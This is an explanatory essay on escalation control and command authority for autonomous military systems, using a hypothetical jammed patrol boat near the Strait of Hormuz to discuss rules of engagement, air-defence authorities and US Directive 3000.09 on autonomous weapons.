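# Escalation control and decision authority for autonomous military systems across land, air, sea, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum

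## What is escalation control, and what does an autonomous system decide?

Escalation control is the effort to keep an armed conflict, or a crisis that could turn into one, within limits that political leaders can accept. Strategists developed most of its vocabulary during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each held enough nuclear weapons to make an uncontrolled conflict catastrophic. Autonomous weapon systems add a new difficulty because, once activated, they can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. They may therefore take an action that widens a conflict without a person ordering it. Much of this difficulty falls on the theatre commander, the officer who commands all forces in one region under national political leaders.

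### A jammed boat near a strait

Suppose a navy keeps an uncrewed patrol boat near a strait that two states dispute. The boat carries a radar, cameras and a machine gun. One night its satellite receiver gives a position four miles inland, the radio link to its operator drops, and two small craft turn towards it at speed. The software aboard must now decide whether to trust the position, whether to stay or go home, whether the craft carry fishermen or a boarding party, and whether to fire. For a machine, "decide" means only that a program picks among options that designers and commanders gave it. People must also choose how to respond. The captain of the nearest warship can go to the boat's aid or hold back, and headquarters can treat the jamming as an attack or as a nuisance.

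Events in the Strait of Hormuz came close to this during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. An expert witness told a British parliamentary hearing that jamming affected 970 ships a day there in June, according to The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026). In September US forces destroyed two small Iranian boats that, by the US account in AP's *US military says it destroyed 2 small Iranian boats*, had tried to seize a Saildrone, a 25-foot surveillance craft that can operate by itself. Iranian state media reported an attack on two fishing boats and said fishermen were missing. Iranian forces had also taken Saildrones at least twice in 2022 and returned them after pressure from the US Navy, according to The Maritime Executive's *IRGC Captures U.S. Drone Sub in Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Much the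 same provocation led to the drones' return in peacetime and the boats' destruction in wartime, which suggests that a fixed rule about "attempted seizure" would capture little of what determines the response.

### What counts as escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds* (Forrest Morgan and four colleagues, RAND, 2008) defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. More violence alone does not meet the definition. American submarines sank few Japanese merchant ships early in the Second World War and eventually wrecked Japan's economy, but no single sinking crossed such a threshold. The atomic bomb on Hiroshima did less damage than the firebombing of Tokyo five months earlier, yet both governments saw it as the start of a new phase of the war.

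Vertical escalation makes a conflict more intense through new kinds of weapons or new classes of targets, for example if the patrol boat opens fire in a strait where nobody has yet fired. Horizontal escalation extends the fighting to territory that the combatants had left alone, for example if the boat's navy bombs a jamming station in a neighbouring state. RAND adds a political dimension, for changes such as more extreme war aims or looser protection of civilians, and acknowledges that the categories overlap. An attack on computer networks could fall into all three.

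How escalation comes about matters more to anyone trying to prevent it. Escalation is deliberate when a combatant knowingly crosses a threshold, hoping to gain by it. In the First World War, Germany began sinking merchant ships without restriction to strangle the British economy. Britain fought on, and the United States entered the war much sooner than Germany had expected. Some deliberate escalation serves mainly as a signal, as when the United States gradually intensified its bombing of North Vietnam from 1965 to suggest that worse would follow.

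Inadvertent escalation also begins with a deliberate act, but the side that acts does not realise it is crossing a line for the other. In late 1950 United Nations forces drove north through Korea. Their leaders had considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. Beijing had tried to warn them, but too subtly, and did not realise that Washington had missed the point. China's entry led to two more years of attrition. Historians long thought the trigger was the approach to the Yalu river, on the Chinese border, but decades later, work in Chinese records pointed to the 38th parallel, much further south.

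Accidental escalation starts from an act that nobody in authority intended. On 24 August 1940, a few German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz. RAND also counts escalation as accidental when troops act on purpose but against their leaders' intent, because they misunderstood or ignored their orders.

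An autonomous weapon can cause either accidental or inadvertent escalation. If the patrol boat's software misidentifies fishermen as a boarding party and fires, the escalation is accidental. If the software correctly follows a rule to fire on any craft within 200 metres, and commanders approved that rule without knowing how the rival would take it, the escalation is inadvertent. The rival sees the same wrecked boats in both cases. RAND traces accidents mostly to front-line crews who misread a map or a target. With software, a front-line error may result from a setting that an engineer or a staff officer chose months before, which crew training cannot correct.

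Each mechanism calls for a different remedy. Commanders try to deter deliberate escalation by threatening to punish it or by making it pointless. To prevent inadvertent escalation, they need to learn the other side's thresholds and make their own clear. To prevent accidents, they need reliable equipment, good training and firm rules of engagement (orders on when, where, against whom and with what force a unit may act). These remedies can work against each other. RAND warns that hair-trigger defences may deter an enemy but also make accidents more likely. It gives the same warning about authority to attack that leaders delegate in advance so that a surprise attack cannot paralyse them. Much of the argument about giving machines permission to respond concerns the same trade-off between deterring an enemy and avoiding accidents.

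It also explains why RAND's researchers preferred to speak of managing escalation. Any party to a conflict can escalate, so no single party can control the process in the ordinary sense. The researchers were also wary of the "escalation ladder", an image that the strategist Herman Kahn popularized in 1965 with a 44-rung version. People climb ladders deliberately, but states sometimes slide into larger wars without intending to. The researchers instead compared escalation to crossing a steep ravine face, with the worst outcome at the bottom.

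### Thresholds and perception

A threshold exists in the minds of the people on each side, even where it follows something physical such as a border. Both sides recognise some thresholds, such as the first use of a nuclear weapon, which almost anyone would see as one. Other thresholds are obvious to only one side. In 1995, late in NATO's air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners used Tomahawk cruise missiles against an air-defence target because the missile suited the job, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw this as a major escalation. Allies can also disagree. Italy refused to host F-117 stealth fighters during that conflict because it thought them highly escalatory, while American officers saw little political difference between a 2,000-pound bomb from an F-117 and one from an ordinary F-16.

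Better intelligence would solve only part of this problem. RAND observes that in many cases the other side forms its view only when the event occurs. It doubted that even American leaders could know beforehand how they would respond to the deliberate destruction of US satellites. Programmers can write only known limits into a machine, such as a line on a chart that a boat must not cross, so they cannot include a threshold that no government has yet formed. Thresholds that emerge in the middle of a conflict are among the hardest to anticipate.

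### Crisis stability

A crisis is stable when neither side feels pressed to strike first. Crisis stability therefore concerns the pressure on both sides before anyone has acted, whereas thresholds concern how one act looks to the other side. The idea of crisis stability owes most to the economist and strategist Thomas Schelling. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined how a small initial chance of attack might grow through a "multiplier" effect, as each side fears the other, then fears what the other's fear may lead it to do. He asked whether two rational players who understood their predicament could still fall victim to it.

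A much simpler calculation than his, with invented numbers, shows this pressure. Suppose peace is worth 100 to each side, striking first 60, and being hit first 0. A side that puts the chance of an enemy attack at *p* can expect 100 × (1 − *p*) from waiting and 60 from striking, so it does better to wait as long as *p* is below 40 per cent. If new weapons raise the value of striking first to 90, it does better to wait only when *p* is below 10 per cent. A side that puts the chance of attack at 15 per cent would have waited before, but now does better to strike. Each side knows that the enemy can make the same calculation, and so has reason to raise its estimate of *p*.

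The weapons in this example have changed, but neither side has become more hostile. Two years later, in *Reciprocal measures for arms stablization* (1960), Schelling concluded that rivals share an interest in forces that are more secure, less prone to accident and less reliant on striking quickly to survive. He was writing about nuclear forces, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that the same logic applies to others. A fleet of uncrewed boats that could do great harm in a first attack, but that the enemy could disable by jamming before it sailed, would give both navies a reason to strike quickly. Stability in this sense keeps a side from attacking mainly because it fears that waiting would be worse, though war can still start for other reasons.

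### Autonomy, function by function

It is more useful to ask which functions a machine performs without a person than whether the whole machine is autonomous. The patrol boat's functions divide roughly as follows.

| Function | What the boat does | How an error could escalate |
|---|---|---|
| Navigate | Finds its position and steers a route | A false position takes it into the rival's waters |
| Detect | Picks out objects with radar and cameras | It reports a craft that is not there |
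| Identify | Sorts an object into a class, such as fishing boat or patrol craft | It classes fishermen as a boarding party |
| Select | Picks the object to act against | It picks a coastguard ship that commanders had placed off limits |
| Engage | Uses force | It keeps firing after the other craft turns away |
| Assess | Estimates the effect and whether to repeat | It records a hit as a miss and attacks again |

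A boat can do any of these on its own and leave the rest to people. The Corsair, a 24-foot American boat, can run autonomously or under remote supervision, according to gCaptain's *U.S. Navy Sea Drones Make Combat Debut in Operations Near Hormuz* (2026). In June 2026, one picked up two American helicopter crew from the sea off Oman. In July, three hit a submarine maintenance facility in the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas. Because the facility does not move, a planner could have chosen it before launch and left the boats only to navigate there and explode. That may not be what happened, since public information often leaves the human role in a particular attack unclear, as the Turkish broadcaster A News noted in an explainer on autonomous weapons.

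An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself. A remotely piloted drone may leave both functions to its operator, even if it flies itself well. According to A News, autonomy does not require artificial intelligence, since a sensor and a fixed description of the target can be enough. Functions that come before target selection, such as navigation, also matter for escalation, because an unarmed boat can drift across a boundary on a false position and start a confrontation. An opponent cannot tell which functions the software performs by looking at the hull. Newsweek's *Iran's Emerging Drone Navy Could Cost the US Dearly* (2026) reports that US forces struck an Iranian uncrewed boat on 29 November 2026 on suspicion of laying mines. An outside observer of such a boat could not see whether a person was steering it remotely.

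### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe the person's role. With a human in the loop, the machine may not engage until a person approves that engagement. With a human on the loop, the machine acts and a person can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody can intervene.

These labels apply to a given function at a given moment, and circumstances can change them. If jamming cuts the patrol boat's link, its operator can neither approve nor veto anything. If the boat needs approval to fire, it cannot fire. If it may fire unless vetoed, it is out of the loop in practice, unless its lost-link behaviour (what it is programmed to do when contact fails) forbids firing. An enemy can therefore change the degree of human control without anyone on the boat's own side choosing to change it.

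Software that only advises a commander raises a different problem. It may rank targets, estimate what the enemy intends or propose a response, and an officer then gives the order. But people who trust a machine too much stop looking for its errors, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes a cycle in which users at first expect more of a new tool than it can do and later, as it improves, may trust it less than it deserves. The danger of over-reliance is greatest when the tool is new. Faulty software on one boat endangers the craft around it, while a faulty estimate at headquarters can shape orders to every ship and aircraft in the region.

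### Levels of command and the spectrum

Those orders pass through several levels. At the tactical level, a ship's captain, a pilot or the commander of a missile battery deals with whatever their sensors and weapons can reach. At the national level, political leaders set the aims of a war and make the most serious decisions themselves. Between these two is what American doctrine calls the operational level, where the theatre commander turns those aims into a campaign.

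Operations in different domains are combined at the theatre level. According to gCaptain, on 12 July 2026 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, sent fighter aircraft, warships, aerial drones and sea drones against Iranian air defences, coastal radars, missile sites and small boats in a single wave. No captain or pilot would have seen the whole of such an operation, but the defender experiences it as a whole. A step that is routine within one domain can also look like escalation to an opponent. In Bosnia in 1995, NATO extended its attacks on air defences from the east of the country to the west as soon as it had enough aircraft, and RAND found that the Serbs read this as a deliberate and significant escalation. A theatre staff that sees all the domains at once has at least a chance of noticing how separate acts add up.

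All the domains also depend on the electromagnetic spectrum, the range of frequencies from radio waves through infrared and visible light to X-rays and beyond. Armed forces use parts of it to communicate, find their position, see by radar and guide weapons, and they try to deny the same uses to an enemy. Because every domain relies on it, some doctrines do not count it as a separate domain. Maj Gen Paul Tedman, a former head of UK Space Command, told the hearing covered by The National that 3,000 systems in an army brigade rely on space. Those systems can reach satellites only through the spectrum.

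Jamming drowns a signal in noise, while spoofing replaces it with a false one, so that a receiver shows a wrong position without warning. Neither takes much power against satellite navigation, because the signals arrive so faint that modest equipment can jam receivers within several miles, as Jacobs explains in *GPS is getting jammed in the Strait of Hormuz*. Working out who caused the interference, and why, is harder. The National describes Iran as the main source in the Gulf, but analysts interviewed early in the war for The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf* thought that the United Arab Emirates and Qatar might be contributing. Such interference can divert satellite-guided weapons from their targets, so the patrol boat may have sailed into an area where someone was using jamming or spoofing for air defence. The boat's software has only the lost signal as evidence,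 whereas a theatre staff can ask whether an ally's transmitter, or one of its own, is responsible.

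## Who may order the use of force in a theatre, and how is that authority passed down?

Political leaders hold the authority to use force, and they pass parts of it down in advance, with conditions. If the theatre staff concludes that a rival's shore station is jamming the patrol boat, the navy could bomb the station, jam it in return, send a warship to help the boat, or do nothing for now. The officer who first learns of the jamming can seldom choose freely among these options. American doctrine shows this process most clearly, because the United States has published more of its procedure than most countries have.

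### From the president to the operator

In American forces, the chain of command for operations runs from the president to the secretary of defense, whom the department now calls the secretary of war, and then directly to the combatant commander. This is the American title for a theatre commander, such as the head of Central Command. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, advises the president and transmits orders but commands no forces in combat. Component commanders serve under the combatant commander and run the theatre's land, sea and air forces, including their ships, squadrons and missile batteries.

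At each level, a superior can delegate authority, giving a subordinate permission in advance to decide something, or withhold it, so that no subordinate may make the decision. In air defence, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the commander of the joint force normally delegates the authority to engage aircraft and missiles to an area air defence commander, who may delegate it again to regional and sector commanders. However, the authority to release the interceptors that protect American territory from long-range ballistic missiles comes from the president. A newer edition of *Countering Air and Missile Threats* appeared in April 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*.

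| Level | Typical decisions about force |
|---|---|
| President and secretary of defense | Approve the standing rules; decide whether US forces may defend allied forces; approve operations to stop and search ships |
| Theatre commander | Adds rules for the region; approves the criteria for calling a target hostile; decides how far down to delegate |
| Component commander | Runs the air-defence plan or the naval campaign; delegates to sectors and task groups |
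| Unit commander | Applies the rules, may tighten them, and defends the unit |
| Operator | Fires on orders, or in personal self-defence unless the unit commander has limited it |

### Standing rules and the measures added to them

Rules of engagement turn this authority into orders. American forces follow a permanent set, the Standing Rules of Engagement, which the secretary of defense approves. The text dates from June 2005 and was still current in 2020. Much of it is secret, but the Department of Defense (2023) released a redacted copy in response to a freedom-of-information request.

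According to *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in a handbook for US military lawyers, one purpose of such rules is to keep American actions from triggering "undesired escalation", meaning forcing a potential opponent to respond in self-defence. The rules also give commanders national policy to follow when they may be unable to reach higher authority.

Commanders adapt the standing rules to a particular mission through supplemental measures. The president, the secretary and the combatant commanders hold permissive measures, which cover weapons and tactics that are off limits until they release them. Lower commanders can use supplemental measures only to add restrictions. If nobody has reserved or restricted a weapon, a commander may use it in any lawful way. A subordinate who tightens rules that the secretary approved must notify the secretary.

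Under such a permissive system, whatever the rules do not restrict is allowed. If a software update lets the patrol boat pick its own targets, the standing rules do not stop a captain from using the new function until someone reserves the decision to use it, although separate American rules on autonomous weapons also apply.

Mission rules can be quite specific. The Joint Chiefs mention rules that forbid fighters from firing at aircraft beyond visual range or across an international boundary. Crossing a national border requires specific authorisation, which leaders can grant in advance, either for the period after hostilities begin or under stated conditions. The same restriction may apply to a surface-to-air missile whose path crosses the border.

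Leaders can also declare an enemy force hostile. American units may then attack its members on sight, unless those members have surrendered or are out of action through wounds or sickness. After the declaration, a unit only has to identify members of the force instead of judging what they are doing, and identification is usually easier for a machine.

### Hostile act, hostile intent and self-defence

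Without a declaration, two tests govern self-defence. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or people and property that its leaders have designated. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against any of these. The tests also cover force, or the threat of force, that directly impedes the forces' mission. Under the standing rules, "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate, and personnel at any level may judge whether a threat is imminent from the facts they have at the time.

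When either test is met, a unit commander has the right and the obligation to defend the unit and other American forces nearby. If time allows, the commander should warn the other side and give it a chance to withdraw. The response may be more intense than the attack, but its nature, duration and scope should not exceed what a decisive response requires. The unit may also pursue its attackers as long as they continue the hostile act or show hostile intent.

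Authority to use force tends to narrow as it passes down the chain of command, except for the right of unit self-defence. A superior may forbid a captain to cross a boundary, stop a merchant ship or use a certain missile on a mission, but the captain may still sink an approaching craft that seems about to attack. Self-defence is therefore the widest authority that units at the lowest level already hold. In a crisis, it is also the most likely basis for a first shot before any leader has ordered an attack.

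A rival's captain presumably has similar authority, which creates the danger of escalation. Suppose a warship trains its guns on two small craft that have turned towards the patrol boat. The leader of the craft may see this as a threat of imminent force. Either side could then fire, believing that the other was about to attack. A clash could therefore begin without either government choosing it, even if both captains obeyed the rules.

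Much therefore depends on how people recognise intent, which the standing rules do not fully define: "No list of actions will, in all cases, define hostile intent." The drafters gave examples, but censors removed most of them from the released copy. Under the surviving guidance on aircraft, commanders should consider that the crew may be lost, in distress, defecting or no longer in control after a hijacking, and that the aircraft may be civilian or uncrewed. An experienced officer can weigh these possibilities, but a programmer has to rely on sensor measurements such as distance, speed and heading, which can be the same for a lost pilot and an attacker.

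Uncrewed craft also raise the question of what a unit is defending when nobody is aboard. The closest the 2005 rules come to an answer is an appendix on recovering government property at sea. If American and foreign forces are both searching for the property, the American commander tells the others by radio that it belongs to the United States and asks them to keep clear. If the foreign forces already hold it, the commander asks for its return, reports to higher authority and requests guidance. Force that disrupts the recovery of specified property counts as a hostile act. These steps resemble the pressure that led Iran to return the Saildrones in 2022. However, parts of the appendix remain secret, and it was written for wreckage and debris, so it is a poor guide to what a captain may do to defend a working drone.

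Some military lawyers think the self-defence rules need correcting for crewed forces too. In *Should the best offense ever be a good defense?*, Corn argued that the rules rest on an incorrect foundation and should be recalibrated. He treats service members as agents of the state rather than as independent actors. This matters for escalation because a sailor who fires in self-defence also commits the state to a use of force. The line between self-defence and the mission is also blurred, and *Rules of Engagement* acknowledges that it can move with the level of command and the circumstances on the ground.

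Recent American policy has given local commanders more discretion in at least one area, defence against drones near military sites in the United States. In December 2025 the Secretary of War signed a memorandum on the subject, replacing about ten older ones. According to the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, commanders on the ground have discretion to defend their airspace against every kind of drone threat. The policy does not cover theatres abroad, but commanders there also have little time to consult a superior when facing small drones.

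### NATO and China

In NATO, the supreme commander in Europe requests rules of engagement for an operation, and the North Atlantic Council, where every member government has a seat, approves them by consensus. The commander can then pass permissions down to subordinates. Each country may still attach caveats that bar its own forces from certain missions, and each keeps its own interpretation of self-defence. Two ships in the same task group may therefore have different permission to fire on the same approaching craft.

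The Joint Chiefs note that local allied commanders may lack the authority to speak for their governments, and that consent from national capitals can come slowly. They recommend that allies agree in advance on missile defence, where there may be only minutes to act. American forces follow a coalition's rules if the secretary orders it, but return to their own while the two governments resolve any apparent conflict over self-defence. Commander Cole of the Royal Navy and other officers wrote a handbook of sample rules for the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo, drawing on practice from many nations, to give countries a common starting point.

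China's chain of command is harder to describe below the top. The Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, directs the five theatre commands it set up in 2016. The army, navy and air force mainly prepare forces for them to use. At each level a political commissar shares responsibility with the commander, and major decisions go through a Communist Party committee. This suggests a stronger habit of referring matters upwards. But China has published nothing comparable to the American standing rules, so outsiders cannot tell how far a Chinese captain may go in self-defence. An American planner has to infer from past encounters how a Chinese ship would treat the patrol boat.

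### Permission to identify and permission to fire

Air defence splits the decision to shoot into more separate authorities than most other kinds of combat do. The Joint Chiefs distinguish three. Identification authority allows a commander to classify an unknown aircraft, for example as friendly, neutral or hostile. Commit authority allows a commander to prepare an engagement, for example by sending a fighter to intercept or ordering a battery to track the target. Engagement authority allows a commander to order the shot.

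One headquarters can hold all three authorities, or a theatre commander can separate them. A sector commander might be allowed to classify an aircraft as hostile and send fighters towards it, but need permission before they fire. According to the Joint Chiefs, the joint force commander may delegate commit authority to the tactical level and keep engagement authority higher up, to prevent a lower command from escalating inadvertently. Forces can then prepare early while a senior officer still controls the step that the enemy is most likely to treat as a threshold. Some risk of escalation remains, because a fighter closing in or a radar locking on can itself look like hostile intent.

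Weapons control status is a standing order that sets how readily air-defence units may fire. It has three settings:

- **Weapons free:** units may fire at any aircraft that they have not positively identified as friendly.
- **Weapons tight:** units may fire only at aircraft that they have identified as hostile.
- **Weapons hold:** units may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order.

The settings differ most in how a unit may treat an unidentified aircraft. Under "free" the unit may shoot it down, while under "tight" it must wait for better evidence. Units may fire in self-defence under all three settings, including "hold".

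The criteria for identifying aircraft matter as much. Positive identification relies on evidence such as a coded radio reply, a visual sighting or the aircraft's point of origin. Procedural identification relies on whether an aircraft keeps to the routes, heights and times agreed for friendly aircraft. A unit may assume that an otherwise unidentified aircraft that breaks these rules is hostile. A friendly pilot whose radio is broken and whose position is wrong could fail both tests.

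Theatre commanders choose how much risk of misidentification to accept. The Joint Chiefs accept that, in a mass raid by aircraft and cruise missiles, a commander may have to rely on weaker identification to keep a missile from getting through, which puts friendly aircraft at greater risk. Relaxing the identification criteria can therefore loosen limits on the use of force across a region even if the weapons control status stays at "tight".

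### How an automatic mode carries out a commander's rules

On a modern warship, some of these decisions can become computer settings. The Aegis combat system on American destroyers and the Patriot missile system on land can identify targets automatically. The Joint Chiefs observe that automatic identification eases the workload and saves time when the sky is crowded. It can also cause attacks on friendly forces or civilians, or give an enemy aircraft unintended protection.

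Both systems can also automate the engagement. On a ship, the captain and staff first program conditions into the computer, based on the rules of engagement and the expected threat. The conditions might describe any object that flies below 100 metres at more than 200 metres a second, approaches from the north and sends no friendly identification signal. The crew then chooses how the system responds to an object that meets them all. In semi-automatic mode, a human must approve the engagement (human in the loop), while in fully automatic mode, the system engages unless a human stops it (human on the loop).

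The captain decides before the target appears, perhaps hours before. The statement is in effect a written test for hostile intent, based on quantities that radar can measure. The test works best against sea-skimming missiles, because few harmless objects behave like them. It is less reliable against small boats, because fishermen and attackers may use similar craft at similar speeds.

In *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the military law professors Cherry and Johnson compared an autonomous system with a platoon of marines. A commander gives the marines a mission and a purpose, and they choose how to carry out the mission within the law, the rules of engagement and other standing orders. A self-driving car similarly selects its actions within limits such as a geographic boundary. Cherry and Johnson concluded that existing law and responsible state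 practice provide enough command and control.

Orders can limit a ship's computer much as they limit a marine, but the comparison works less well for judgement. A marine who finds a wedding where the order assumed an enemy post can see that the order no longer fits. The ship's computer can detect only the changes that somebody wrote into its conditions, so the crew has to watch for any others and switch the automatic mode off in time. Several accidents with automatic systems began when crews did not do this.

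### Cyber operations and jamming

Authority over cyber operations usually starts higher. In 2012 President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20, a secret order that leaked the following year. It required the president's specific approval for cyber operations likely to have significant consequences, such as deaths, serious damage to property or retaliation against the United States. President Trump replaced it in 2018 with a classified memorandum that allows the president to delegate defined operations to the secretary of defense. This moved some approvals down a level, but the secretary still ranks above the theatre commander. A separate headquarters, US Cyber Command, also controls most of the specialist units. The standing rules cover information operations in a separate classified section.

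There are practical reasons to keep authority over offensive cyber operations at a senior level. Malicious software can spread to networks in countries outside the conflict. Using secret access to an enemy system may also reveal that access, which could end years of intelligence collection through it.

Jamming is authorised through a different channel. An aircraft or ship can usually jam a missile that is homing in on it as part of its own defence. Wider jamming needs coordination, because friendly and enemy forces, civilian ships and rescue services may share the same part of the spectrum. American theatre staffs keep a joint restricted frequency list with three categories. Friendly forces must never deliberately jam "taboo" frequencies, such as international distress channels. "Protected" frequencies carry friendly traffic for a particular operation. "Guarded" frequencies are enemy frequencies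 that intelligence staff are listening to, so a commander has to weigh the benefit of jamming them against the information they would lose.

The approval level therefore does not always match the amount of violence. A captain who sees two craft about to attack can sink them in self-defence without seeking approval, but may need permission from far up the chain of command to disable the network that guides them, even if nobody would be hurt. A theatre commander who wants a milder response than a missile may wait longer for approval. Leaders can shorten the delay by approving particular cyber or jamming options before a crisis, but they must then predict how the enemy will interpret those options.

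### Mission command and the pull towards the centre

Mission command (*Auftragstaktik* in German) means telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaving them to decide how. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* (Simonetti and Tripodi, 2020) traces it to the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke the elder, whose armies had grown too spread out for him to direct in detail. He gave general directives and encouraged his officers to think for themselves. Between the world wars, German doctrine extended this freedom to junior leaders, and the army invested heavily in educating officers who could use it well.

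American air forces describe a related idea as centralised control and decentralised execution. A senior commander sets priorities for the whole air campaign, while the lowest practical level works out how to fly each mission. Surface-based air defence can similarly operate under decentralised control, in which a higher headquarters monitors its batteries and normally intervenes only to prevent an attack on friendly aircraft or to stop several batteries from firing at the same target. Under centralised control, the headquarters assigns each target itself.

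Modern communications make it tempting to intervene more often, because a general who can watch live video from a drone can also tell its crew what to do. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) reports that senior commanders came close to directing missions this way in several recent operations, and warns that the practice may fail in fast, heavy combat. Simonetti and Tripodi fear that commanders will change from coaches into chess players who move every piece. If political leaders can direct a single aircraft, they may bypass the theatre headquarters and the staff whose advice might restrain them. Simonetti and Tripodi worry that faster, more automated forces could even tempt leaders into preventive war.

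There is a strong case for central control in a crisis. A local commander who acts boldly on a superior's intent may win a skirmish but cross an escalation threshold that only national leaders understand. Senior leaders therefore often keep engagement authority at the beginning of a conflict and delegate it once both sides are fighting openly.

A pre-set automatic mode resembles delegation because the machine acts without further approval, but it also resembles central control because a distant headquarters may have set its conditions in advance. The Joint Chiefs tell air-defence planners to prepare decentralised procedures because jamming or an attack on a headquarters can cut units off. If communications fail, a ship's captain still knows what the theatre commander wanted and can reconsider how to achieve it, whereas the uncrewed patrol boat has only the instructions stored aboard.

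## What do current rules on autonomous weapons require of commanders?

In the United States, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires commanders to use autonomous weapons only in ways that match their design, testing and approval. It is the main US policy on writing and testing the instructions these weapons carry and on approving the weapons for service. It leaves most questions about escalation to other orders. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first edition in November 2012, and the current one took effect on 25 January 2023.

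### Which weapons the directive covers

Under the directive, a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself is autonomous even if an operator can override it. A destroyer's Aegis system therefore qualifies in its fully automatic mode. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group would be a particular flotilla, for example, rather than a general type of vessel.

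The same boat is therefore a semi-autonomous weapon when its operator orders it to attack the two craft now approaching, and an autonomous one when the operator orders it to attack any small craft that enters the strait in the next hour. A homing missile that finds its target after launch still counts as semi-autonomous, as long as its users fire it in a way that makes it likely to find only the target they chose. Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need an update because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

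The directive does not apply to mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, unarmed platforms or cyberspace capabilities. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office in charge of the policy, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add them to the directive. The exclusions for cyberspace capabilities and unarmed platforms matter for escalation. The directive requires no approval for a program that autonomously breaks into an enemy's air-defence network or for an unarmed surveillance boat, although such boats have already caused confrontations in the Strait of Hormuz.

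### Human judgment, time and area

The directive's central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". It also does not require a human in the loop. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, made this point about the 2012 edition, and it remains true of the current one. The required judgment can come hours before a shot, when a captain sets up a ship's automatic mode.

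More specific rules partly define what the principle requires. The department must test each weapon in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts and takes countermeasures. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off. People who authorise or operate the weapon must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

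The most useful rule for controlling escalation requires an autonomous weapon to complete an engagement within a period and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must stop or obtain further input from the operator. Suppose a captain allows an autonomous boat to defend itself until six in the morning, within two miles of a buoy. If the boat is chasing an attacker when it reaches the two-mile limit, it must break off or get permission to continue.

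However, the directive sets no maximum for these limits. Another captain could allow fifty miles and a month, and the boat would comply as long as it kept to those limits. The directive also does not reserve the choice of limits for a particular level of command, so a theatre commander who wants to require their own approval for any area that touches a rival's waters has to issue a separate order.

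### When the link fails

If jamming cuts the link, the boat cannot get input from its operator at the two-mile line, so its only remaining choice is to stop. But the rule applies only when the boat cannot finish the engagement within its limits. If the attackers stay inside the two miles, the directive does not require an approved autonomous weapon to cease fire merely because it has lost contact.

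Under a more direct rule in the 2012 edition, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform that lost its communications link could not begin to choose targets that an authorised person had not already selected. The 2023 edition has no separate clause on lost communications, but its classification rules partly cover this case. A weapon that starts choosing its own targets when contact fails has an autonomous mode and may therefore need senior approval, which means officials can now permit what the 2012 edition prohibited.

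The directive's definition of failure also covers lost communications, listing jamming, spoofing and degraded links among the causes. Designers must reduce the probability and consequences of failure until the risk of unintended engagements is acceptable. The Department of Defense adds that this does not require the lowest possible risk, which would mean never engaging. The directive leaves a boat's designers and the commanders who use it to decide how it should behave when its link drops, whether by returning to port, waiting or continuing to defend itself.

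### Senior review and its exemptions

Most new autonomous weapons need approval twice, before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also agree the first time, and the under secretary for acquisition the second. The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon can stay within its limits of time and area, that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

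Four kinds of use need no senior review.

| Exempt use | An example in the strait |
|---|---|
| A semi-autonomous weapon with no autonomous mode | The boat attacks only the two craft that its operator selected |
| Supervised defence of a crewed platform or staffed base against urgent or massed attacks, with materiel (equipment) as the target | A destroyer's automatic system shoots down incoming missiles |
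| Supervised defence of an uncrewed vehicle or vessel, with materiel as the target | The patrol boat shoots at a drone that is diving towards it |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel | A transmitter automatically jams a drone's radio link |

As safety policy the exemptions are reasonable. Defensive systems have little time to act, and most of the exempt ones have an operator who can intervene. In a crisis, though, the first shot is also likely to come from self-defence. An automatic jammer can interfere with a rival's aircraft or ships without the department's most senior officials ever having reviewed it. (The 2012 edition gave some forms of electronic attack as an example of the last exemption.)

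The exemption for uncrewed vessels also requires that they be supervised, which the directive defines as being designed to let operators intervene before damage becomes unacceptable. The patrol boat meets this definition when it leaves port with a working link. The directive does not specify whether the boat still qualifies after losing its link, or how to treat people aboard a small craft that the boat's software classes as materiel.

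Any of the senior reviewers may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review in cases of urgent military need. A crisis in which a theatre commander wants more boats within days could easily qualify.

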